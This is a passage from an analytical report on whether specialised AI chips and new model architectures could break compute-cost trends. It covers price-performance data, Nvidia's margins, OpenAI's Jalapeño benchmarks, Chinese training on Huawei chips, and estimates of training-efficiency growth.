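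The comparison is between Pathway's hardware cost and the price OpenAI charges customers, which also has to cover overheads and profit. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues give a cost of $0.00265 for a standard run with the same score, which reduces the advantage over Luna to about threefold. Reviewers from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the score without access to the model's parameters, but they also co-wrote the paper.

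Pathway trained BDH-CQ specifically on puzzles of this type, whereas Luna is a general language model. BDH-CQ's failures also suggest that its skills are narrow. After seeing examples with two to four bars, it could almost always sort five bars by height, but it sorted eight correctly in only 1 of 24 cases. It never solved a puzzle that required both swapping two colours and moving the pattern, although it always solved puzzles that required the move alone. Larger models are also far more accurate. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 97–98%, at about $0.50–0.60 a puzzle.

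Small models aren't always cheap either. HRM and TRM need further training for each new set of ARC puzzles, and Engdahl and colleagues cite costs of $1.48 and $1.76 per puzzle, more than twice the cost of the much more accurate frontier models.

Evidence from general language would matter more for forecasts. A text version of HRM has reached 1 billion parameters, and Engdahl and colleagues describe its results on knowledge, reading and mathematics as strong. They also write that early experiments with BDH-CQ's architecture at 1 billion to 600 billion parameters follow "Transformer-like scaling laws", but they give no data and keep the details of the design secret. If so, larger versions improve roughly as Transformers do, but this wouldn't show that they need less training compute for the same capability.

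### Winning because the chips fit

New architectures may look unpromising partly because today's chips don't suit them. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

"The Hardware Lottery" uses neural networks as its main example of an idea held back by unsuitable hardware. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled one instruction at a time and had too little memory bandwidth. Researchers made progress when they began using GPUs, which were designed for graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

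Hooker also describes capsule networks, a design for recognising images that may have lost out because of hardware. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because they depended on operations other than multiplying large tables of numbers. She concedes that it is hard to tell whether such an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so capsule networks may simply have been a worse idea.

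The alternatives that have reached large scale fit her argument, since their designers adapted them to GPUs. Moonshot limited how quickly K3's memory can fade, which, according to SGLang, keeps the numbers in a range where tensor cores can run the whole calculation. Pathway also built a version of its architecture for GPUs.

Chips that run only Transformers would give the Transformer a larger advantage over other architectures. Suppose such a chip runs a Transformer at a fifth of a GPU's cost, and a new architecture needs a third of the arithmetic but runs only on GPUs. The Transformer is still cheaper, so companies have little reason to switch. A forecaster who multiplied the two savings would predict a 15-fold saving, but the real one would be fivefold because the new architecture can't run on the chip. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed around Transformers could lead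 researchers to neglect text diffusion. The risk to research is smaller as long as developers train new models on GPUs and TPUs, which can run almost any design.

A new architecture could also make the specialised chips obsolete. In the same example, one that needed a tenth of the Transformer's arithmetic would cost half as much on a GPU as the Transformer does on its specialised chip, which would give the owner a reason to replace the chips early. Hooker cites a rule of thumb that a chip pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years, and development takes another two or three. The designer therefore has to guess which models people will be running about five years later.

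Changes smaller than a full replacement can cause problems for specialised chips too. In the two years between Etched's announcement of Sohu and its first working chip, DeepSeek adopted learned sparse attention and Moonshot built Kimi Linear. A chip with fixed circuits for the kind of attention used in 2024 might have run such models slowly or not at all, even though they are closely related to the Transformer.

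Etched first responded to this objection in 2024 by arguing that a rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than Transformers ran on Etched's Sohu chip, and that if one did, Etched would build a chip for it too. The company has since moved to a more flexible chip. Taalas relies on its promised two-month turnaround for new models, but a model that uses a different kind of calculation might require changes to more than two metal layers.

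Faster chip design would weaken the hardware lottery, because designers could wait to see which architecture succeeds. Moonshot reports that K3 designed a chip in a single 48-hour run, for a tiny model that shares K3's architecture. The chip exists only in simulation and uses a library of parts for a manufacturing process many generations old. The run also didn't include manufacturing the chip, testing it or writing reliable software for it, which are the slowest and most expensive steps.

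## What prices and measurements show about custom chips

Designers of specialised chips claim gains of ten, twenty or a hundred times over GPUs. Prices and benchmark results give some idea of how much of that buyers get. The best price data cover chips that Google and Amazon already use in large numbers. The most detailed recent speed tests are of Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom, a company that turns other firms' chip designs into finished products.

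### What a dollar of chip buys

The estimate that price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year comes from Epoch AI, which tracked 24 chips over the 12 quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025. It measures a chip's performance as its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the chips sold by their total cost in 2025 dollars, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more.

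Cost-effectiveness grew by an average of 49% a year over the study's three years, but the rate rose from 6% to roughly 100% when Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate spending. The average is the same over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016, and this also works out to 49% a year. Nvidia introduced tensor cores during that time, so the long-run rate already includes one large step towards specialisation.

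The table gives Epoch AI's values for the last quarter of 2025, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Chip | Peak performance per dollar | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

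On these figures, a dollar spent on the TPU v6e buys 2.5 times as much peak speed as a dollar spent on the GB300. Trainium2 and the TPU v6e together made up only 5% of spending, so they raised the quarter's average peak speed per dollar by about 7%. If every buyer could have switched to the TPU v6e at Google's cost, that average would have risen 2.5-fold, equal to 2.3 years of progress at the usual rate.

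### How much of the gap is Nvidia's profit

Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI estimates what they pay the partners that manufacture those chips. That price includes the partners' profit but no profit for Google or Amazon.

Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. This means Nvidia spends about $25 to make products that it sells for $100. If the same margin applied to the GB300 and Nvidia sold it at cost, the chip's value in the table would rise from 2.33 to about 9.2, well above the TPU's 5.88.

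That comparison is unfair to Google, because the TPU's price still includes the partner's profit. Removing that profit also would put the TPU ahead of the GB300 only if the partner's margin were above 36%. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, doesn't publish that margin. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told Reuters that custom chips earn it less than networking switches do because they need so much expensive memory, TechCentral reports. Profit margins could account for the whole price gap, so the price data don't show that Google's engineers have designed a better chip than Nvidia's.

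A company that designs its own chips can save Nvidia's margin only once. If it saved the whole margin, the same money would buy four times as much computing power, equal to three and a half years of normal progress. After that, its costs would fall only as fast as chips improved. It would actually save less, because it has to pay its own designers and a partner such as Broadcom. It also has to buy memory, which Epoch AI puts at nearly two thirds of the component costs of AI chips. Nvidia could produce a similar jump by cutting its prices. If competition pushed its gross margin down to 50%, its prices would halve without any improvement in its chips.

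Companies that rent custom chips may get none of the saving. In a test reported by Aigazine, Artificial Analysis divided each chip's rental price by the tokens it produced while running Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens a second for each user. A million tokens cost $1.06 on the H100 and $5.13 on the TPU v6e. The TPU has nearly six times the H100's peak speed per dollar at Google's cost, but was almost five times as expensive for an outside customer. Google's rental profit explains some of the reversal. Software may also explain some of it, because a chip's owner can adapt its models to the hardware in a way that a customer running someone else's model can't.

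### What OpenAI measured on Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, an inference chip, on 24 June and planned to start using it by the end of the year. The company promised "substantially better" performance per watt than the best existing chips but gave no figures. Tan claimed only that Jalapeño was as good as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or Google's TPUs.

OpenAI presented the figures on 25 August at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference. It had run three openly available models on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000 for each request. The results below are from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), with Jalapeño's figure first in each pair.

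| Model | Nvidia chip | Tokens a second per kilowatt, at full load | Shortest time to complete a request | Fastest speed for one user, in tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 and 1.80 seconds | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 and 5.99 seconds | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 and 5.31 seconds | 694 and 182 |

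Jalapeño therefore did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt and finished a request 1.7 to 3.6 times sooner. OpenAI also reported advantages of 54 to 104 times, but these come from an extreme comparison, in which each user receives 169 tokens a second. To reach that speed, the GB300 has to serve so few people that most of its capacity sits idle, while Jalapeño can still serve a large batch. The 104-fold figure matters to a company that wants to give many people very fast answers, but it is a poor guide to the cost of ordinary use.

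Measuring performance per kilowatt also helps Jalapeño. OpenAI divided each result by the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Per chip, the GB300 did about 20% more work on DeepSeek R1 and 30% more on Kimi K2.5, although it is larger, with two big pieces of silicon to Jalapeño's one. OpenAI had a good reason to care about power, because its data centres are short of electricity rather than money or floor space, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026).

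Shan and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis watched OpenAI's engineers run the benchmark in their laboratory and confirmed that the answers on a mathematics test were as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the visitors did not see the full set of tests or any results from AgentX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark of long sessions with AI agents. SemiAnalysis explains that such sessions fill a chip's memory and force the system to move stored conversations between machines, which short single requests do not test.

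Blackwell was also a weak comparison, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses the same new type of memory as Jalapeño and reached customers earlier. Shan and colleagues compared OpenAI's results with the best published ones for Rubin, which came from Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt, but almost the same number per dollar once they counted all the costs of owning and running the systems. OpenAI pays Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than Nvidia's, so Rubin would have been cheaper at equal margins.

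Jalapeño could still overtake Rubin, because only Rubin ran with speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the chip reads the large model's parameters less often. Shan and colleagues expect this to cut the cost per token by a factor of three to five. The saving is probably smaller on a busy chip, which has less spare computing capacity for checking guesses. Rubin's software, which was new in July, also has room to improve.

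Few of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips are in use so far. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems in place this year, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the first production run at the end of 2027. On 1 December, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* reported, citing The Information, that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in one data centre. At 160 kilowatts per set of 128, that is at most 240,000 chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. OpenAI also intends to buy TPUs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026), so it evidently does not expect its own chip to meet its needs soon.

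### Why peak speed is a poor guide

Jalapeño beat the GB300 despite having a lower peak speed. Tom's Hardware lists its peak at 13.4 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, against 15 quadrillion for the GB300. But Jalapeño's memory bandwidth is 15.4 TB/s, almost twice the GB300's 8 TB/s.

At full load, the arithmetic units are the main limit, and Jalapeño has 1.8 times the GB300's peak speed per watt. OpenAI measured a similar advantage of 1.5 to 1.7 times, so the two chips used a similar share of their peak. When serving one user, a chip spends most of its time reading parameters from memory, and Jalapeño was about four times as fast as the GB300. OpenAI attributes part of that lead to a layout that keeps data close to the circuits that use it and shortens the delays when chips exchange results.

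Nvidia's own H200 is a cleaner example because it has the same processor and peak speed as the H100, and only the memory differs. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 GB and 4.8 TB/s for the H200, against 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the H200 runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so the extra capacity probably accounts for the rest of the speedup. With 8-bit parameters, the model takes up 70 GB, which leaves 10 GB for users' conversations on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200. Epoch AI's price-performance study uses the H100's specifications for both chips, so none of this improvement appears in the 49%.

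### An index for agents

In November 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index to deal with this problem. The index estimates how many AI agents a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian site ixbt, reports that each agent in the workload has a history of 262,000 tokens already in memory and that each request adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on a chip's arithmetic speed, the size and bandwidth of its memory, its connections to other chips and the short number formats it supports.

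Memory size matters a lot with conversations this long. Llama 3.3 70B stores 163,840 numbers for each token, so at 8 bits each, a conversation of 262,000 tokens needs about 43 GB of cache. That is less than Etched's figures for a model of that size would imply. An H200 can hold the model's parameters and one such conversation, while a GB300, with 288 GB of memory, can hold the parameters and five. The GB300 also has higher bandwidth, handles 4-bit numbers and comes in racks of 72 closely connected chips that can share a large model. On Epoch AI's index, one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s.

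Epoch AI applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, their total capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their total peak speed with 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold. So the average unit of peak speed could support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Blackwell chips made up 50% of the peak speed but 73% of the capacity for agents. Google's TPU v7 supplied about 14% of that capacity.

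This supports one claim of people who expect specialised chips to break the trend, that the usual measurements miss large improvements. But most of this improvement came from Nvidia's GPUs. The GB300 scores 3.8 times as high as the H100 on Epoch AI's measure of peak performance and 2.33 times as high per dollar, so it must cost about 1.6 times as much. Eight times the capacity for agents at 1.6 times the price is a fivefold gain per dollar, more than twice the gain in peak performance per dollar.

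The index is calculated from specifications and doesn't account for the quality of a chip's software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3 running on the GB300, actual throughput was about half the prediction. The growth estimate of 4.6 would still be right if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but it is too high if older chips with mature software come closer to their predicted speed.

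The gain is much larger on a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that replays recorded sessions of coding agents. Nvidia reports that the GB300 supported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's eightfold gain per chip is only about fourfold per watt, because the GB300 has twice the H200's rated power. Two reasonable tests of work with agents can therefore differ fivefold on the same pair of chips. Nvidia's figure is the best result at one of the benchmark's speed targets, and the recorded sessions averaged about 27,000 tokens rather than 262,000.

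Epoch AI expects growth to slow. It estimates that capacity per chip will rise 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Rubin, after rising eightfold from the H200 to the GB300. Extrapolating from the past year's rate would mean treating one unusually large gain as a lasting trend.

### What start-ups promised and what arrived

In 2024, Etched promised that one Sohu chip would do the work of twenty H100s. By the time it shipped its first rack in July 2026, Nvidia had been selling the GB300 for a year. The GB300's peak speed with 4-bit numbers is 7.6 times the H100's with 8-bit numbers, so the promised Sohu chip would do the work of fewer than three GB300s on tasks limited by arithmetic. Rubin, at 35 quadrillion operations a second across its two pieces of silicon, would nearly match the promised chip. Even if Etched had delivered what it promised, the two-year delay would have eliminated most of its advantage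 over Nvidia.

Chips from Groq and Cerebras, which keep models in fast on-chip memory, have been unusually fast. GMI Cloud's *Fastest LLM Inference Platform Comparison* (2026) gives 476 tokens a second for Groq and 3,000 for Cerebras on GPT-OSS 120B, one of the models OpenAI used to test Jalapeño. GMI Cloud describes both as 10 to 20 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs, but in OpenAI's test Nvidia's GB200 reached 535 tokens a second for one user, slightly more than Groq's figure. Jalapeño reached 1,459, about half of Cerebras's figure. These comparisons cover only single-user speed, and the GB200 reaches its top speed at a very high cost per token.

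### A discount or faster growth

The two custom chips in Epoch AI's data lost much of their lead over Nvidia's best chip. When the TPU v6e went on sale in 2024, it offered 6.3 times as much peak speed per dollar as the H100. By the end of 2025, it offered 2.5 times as much as the GB300. Trainium2's lead fell from 4.7 times to 1.9 times. If custom chips were improving faster than GPUs, their lead would grow with each generation. These figures are weak evidence about future custom chips, because they compare the same two products, at fixed prices, with newer competitors, and Epoch AI publishes no separate value for the TPU v7. The second and third generations of Jalapeño, which OpenAI is working on, will be a better test.

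The evidence so far is consistent with custom chips giving a one-off discount, mostly from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. A company that starts designing its own chips might get two or three years of price-performance improvement early, after which its costs would fall at about the usual rate. Google has used TPUs since 2015, so the costs of its frontier models already reflect most of the discount.

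## Whether chips built to run models also speed up their development

OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference, and most of the start-ups' chips are for inference too. Such a chip makes it cheaper to serve customers, but it changes forecasts of frontier progress only if it also makes the next model cheaper or faster to develop. It could do so because running models is a growing part of development, but the rest of development needs hardware that inference chips often lack.

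### What training needs from a chip

During inference, a chip can discard the results of one block once the next block has used them, apart from the keys and values in the attention cache. Training has to keep many more of these intermediate results, called activations, because the backward pass goes through the blocks in reverse order and needs the activations from each one. If a developer saves only the input to each block of Llama 3.1 405B, each token requires 126 × 16,384 numbers, or 4.1 MB at 16 bits, so a training text of 8,192 tokens takes up 34 GB. The chips then have to recalculate everything inside the blocks during the backward pass, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

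The optimiser usually takes up even more memory. The backward pass computes a gradient for each parameter, which indicates which way to change it and how strongly. The AdamW optimiser keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. In a common arrangement, each average takes 4 bytes per parameter, an exact copy of the parameter takes 4 more, and the working copy and the latest gradient take 2 each. At 16 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs 6.5 terabytes, sixteen times as much as it needs for inference with 8-bit numbers. Storing this in SRAM would take 148 of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips.

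Training also needs more precise arithmetic than running a model does. Each training step changes most parameters by a tiny fraction of their value, and a chip that handled only numbers with very few digits would lose many of these changes to rounding.

The largest difference is in the connections between chips. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained its Super model on texts of a million tokens. Nvidia cut each text into 16 pieces, split tables of parameters eight ways and spread the model's experts over 64 groups of chips. At least 128 chips therefore worked on each text at once and had to exchange results throughout the calculation. Chips that work on different texts also have to combine their gradients after every step, so a slow connection can hold up thousands of them. A company that serves a model to customers can instead run many separate copies that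 never communicate with each other.

The head of Rebellions, which makes inference chips, argues that training and inference need different chips (Athow and Hale, 2026, *‘Those two jobs need different physics’*). He has a commercial interest in that view, and Google and Amazon each make chips that do both jobs.

### Frontier models trained on other chips

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own TPUs, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. In April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips and called Amazon its primary training provider, but it didn't say how many it used for training and how many for serving customers. Frontier training therefore does not depend on Nvidia. But TPUs and Trainium chips are general accelerators with plenty of memory and fast connections, and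 they already appear in Epoch AI's price data.

The evidence from China is harder to assess. According to an account from October 2026, a Chinese laboratory pre-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 50,000 domestic chips, and the model's design is unpublished. These details match LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reported the model's release on 30 June, so the October account almost certainly repeats older news.

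Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about a quarter of Llama 3.1 405B's. In tests that Meituan mostly ran itself, the model scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. This puts LongCat-2.0 fairly close to the frontier of mid-2026 in coding, but The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* finds it further behind on some other tests.

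Nobody outside Meituan can confirm which chips it used. The Decoder reports that it used more than 50,000 domestic chips. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* traces that number to Chinese media and finds no official total. Observers inferred from clues such as memory size and network speed that the chip was Huawei's Ascend 910C. Without the chip's name, outsiders cannot check whether foreign suppliers made any part of it.

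Meituan says the pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days". If it took two million, which is 40 days on 50,000 chips, each chip did about 58 trillion useful FLOP a second, a sixth of what DeepSeek got from Nvidia's H800. Meituan's wording is too loose for a firm estimate, but it suggests that the chips may have been much less productive than Nvidia's.

A Huawei-led team claims to have post-trained DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek had already done the pre-training, which is most of the work.

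China Telecom has given a clearer account of pre-training on Huawei's chips. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số* reports that the company trained Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The 910C multiplies matrices well but is weaker at other arithmetic, and its memory is limited. China Telecom therefore built a wider model with 45 layers instead of 60, which sped up training by about 10%. It also avoided placing successive layers on different chips, which raised throughput by 16.1%.

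Other Chinese developers are making the same change. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. DeepSeek plans to use more Huawei chips for training, which its founder called one of the company's biggest strategic bets, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*. Huawei sells the chips in large, closely connected groups that work as a single computer. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* reports Huawei's claim that its newest group can train models with up to 10 trillion parameters. American export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to switch even if domestic chips cost more per useful FLOP, so the switch is not evidence of cheaper training.

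### Generating attempts for reinforcement learning

Inference chips can contribute to training most directly in reinforcement learning, where they can generate the model's attempts at a task. Training chips then update the parameters and send them back to the inference chips. Taalas's HC1 can't do this because its parameters are fixed, but a chip that loads parameters from memory could. Developers would have to make sure that the two kinds of chip calculate almost the same probabilities, because differences in rounding can make training unstable.

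The saving depends on how much of the run's cost goes on generating attempts:

saving on the whole run = 1 ÷ (1 − generation share + generation share ÷ saving on generation)

If generation accounts for 60% of a run's cost and becomes 10 times cheaper, the run costs 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original cost, so it is about 2.2 times cheaper. The table shows how the overall saving changes with generation's share of the cost.

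| Generation's share of the cost | Generation 10 times cheaper | Generation free |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times cheaper | 1.7 times cheaper |
| 60% | 2.2 times cheaper | 2.5 times cheaper |
| 80% | 3.6 times cheaper | 5 times cheaper |
| 90% | 5.3 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper |

The 60% is a plausible illustration, because frontier companies don't publish this share. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic if the model learns from each token once. Generation takes a larger share of the time because it uses the chips less efficiently. If utilisation were 30% for learning and just under 7% for generation, generation would take 60% of the time. Average utilisation would then be 16%, within the 5–20% range that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning. If the average were 10%, with learning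 still at 30%, generation would take 75% of the time.

Evidence from existing chips suggests a much smaller saving on generation than tenfold. OpenAI measured Jalapeño doing up to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the cost of generation fell by the same factor, and generation made up 60% of the run's cost, the cost of the whole run would fall by a factor of only 1.4.

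Speed could matter more than cost, because the model often has to finish its attempts before it can learn from them. Suppose each attempt is 100,000 tokens long and a training run needs 1,000 rounds of attempts, one after another. At 169 tokens a second, the fastest the GB300 reached with DeepSeek R1, generation alone would take about seven days. At Jalapeño's 700 tokens a second, it would take less than two. Developers already recover some of this time by updating the model while it writes the next attempts. A faster AI chip also can't shorten the time spent waiting for ordinary software, such as a program the model is testing.

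### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

A few years ago, cheaper generation would have made little difference to the cost of training a frontier model. Most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The techniques behind reasoning models changed this around September 2024. Tripling the compute for post-training became at least as useful as tripling it for pre-training, and developers could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

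Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same overall performance would require only $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the high-quality data. A larger model takes longer to run through the simulated tasks used in post-training, and each change to the method needs testing. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. OpenAI therefore post-trained a smaller model as far as it could and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

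A faster inference chip might have eased one of these constraints by running a large model through the tasks more quickly. OpenAI would still have needed people to design the tasks and collect the data.

GPT-5 was probably not cheaper to develop, even though its final training run used less compute. OpenAI's annual spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Someone who tracked only final training runs would have seen compute decline while total development effort was growing.

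Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. If the two stages cost the same, making all of post-training 2.2 times cheaper would make the complete run about 1.4 times cheaper. When post-training was 1% of the cost, the same improvement would have saved about half a percent of the total. Inference chips have therefore become more relevant to training, even without any change in the chips.

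Epoch AI did not expect such rapid growth to last much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up a large part of the budget. It expected total training compute to start rising again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

### Synthetic data, longer reasoning and AI researchers

Producing synthetic data is pure inference, so a company would get the full benefit of a cheaper chip. The model that generates the data doesn't change during the work, so even a chip with the model's parameters built in could do it, if the model were good enough. Companies don't publish how much compute they use this way, and the amount can be zero, since Microsoft AI chose to pre-train without synthetic data. In its scenario, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading AI company will eventually use 20% of its compute to generate training data. Epoch AI notes that when a large model generates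 data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one.

Cheaper inference can also improve a finished model's results, because users can afford longer reasoning or more attempts at a problem. Poolside's Laguna, for instance, scores more than twice as high on a software test when it reasons before answering. People can therefore do more with the best models at a given price, even if companies train new ones no faster. But each increase in reasoning usually adds less than the one before, and a model can't solve some problems however long it works on them.

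Serving customers also competes with research for a company's compute budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and development. If specialised chips had cut the price of that inference by 90%, OpenAI could have moved $1.8 billion to research, an increase of 36%. It might instead have cut its prices and served more customers. The split may have changed a great deal since 2024, because Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

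AI agents that do research could have a larger effect. AI 2027 projects that a leading company will use only 5–10% of its compute to run them, so making them ten times cheaper to run would free less than a tenth of the budget. But if the company kept spending the same amount on agents, it would have ten times as much AI labour. Whether that speeds up research depends on how much the agents need compute for experiments. AI 2027 projects that their experiments will take 35% of compute, several times as much as running the agents. Many of those experiments would be training runs, which need training chips. With the same compute for experiments, ten times as many agents could choose experiments more carefully and write better code, but they couldn't run ten times as many experiments.

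### What research compute goes on

Final training runs account for about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending, so an inference chip's effect on development depends mostly on how much it speeds up the work that uses the other nine tenths. Epoch AI concludes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to inference or final training runs.

The two Chinese companies in Denain and Wu's study also spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, though their budgets were far smaller, at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Excluding that model's training run lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the research that went into the model.

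These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because some jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. A company could eliminate part of that waste on its existing chips with better scheduling and software.

None of these estimates separates inference from training within research. If inference made up 37% of research compute spending, making it ten times cheaper would reduce the total cost by a factor of 1.49, equal to one year of normal progress in price-performance. To halve the total cost, inference would have to make up 56% of spending. AI 2027 projects that generating data and running AI researchers will together take 25–30% of a leading company's compute. A tenfold saving on both would let the company do only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much work with the same budget. Any savings on generating attempts for reinforcement learning would add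 to this.

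## How fast training efficiency improves, and whether gains hold at large scale

Forecasters who extend past trends need growth rates for both chips and training efficiency, but the efficiency rate is much less certain. Estimates range from less than 2 times a year to 60 times. Efficiency would grow 16-fold over four years if it doubled annually, but about 13 million-fold if it grew 60-fold annually.

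Many forecasts assume a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, which matches the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper covers models from 2012 to 2023, includes only pre-training, and measures performance by loss. Later estimates are higher, partly because they use test scores and include some gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one index. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measures how quickly developers match an existing capability with less compute. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who had worked on the first two papers, reviewed the evidence and gave his best guess. The table lists the four estimates in the same order.

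| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| Index of many tests, mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95% interval, across model families) |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times, depending on the average used | 2 to 200 (80% interval around an overall guess of 20) |
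| All training, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Ho calls the evidence shoddy, but he still thinks training efficiency is likely improving several-fold each year, because different methods support that estimate. He also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 and the newer gpt-oss-20b. The newer model does much better on the knowledge test MMLU, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain each year.

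Whether a gain counts as a trend break depends partly on the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. A fiftyfold gain, roughly what Magic claims, equals 3.6 years of progress if efficiency triples each year, but 1.7 years if it grows tenfold each year.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

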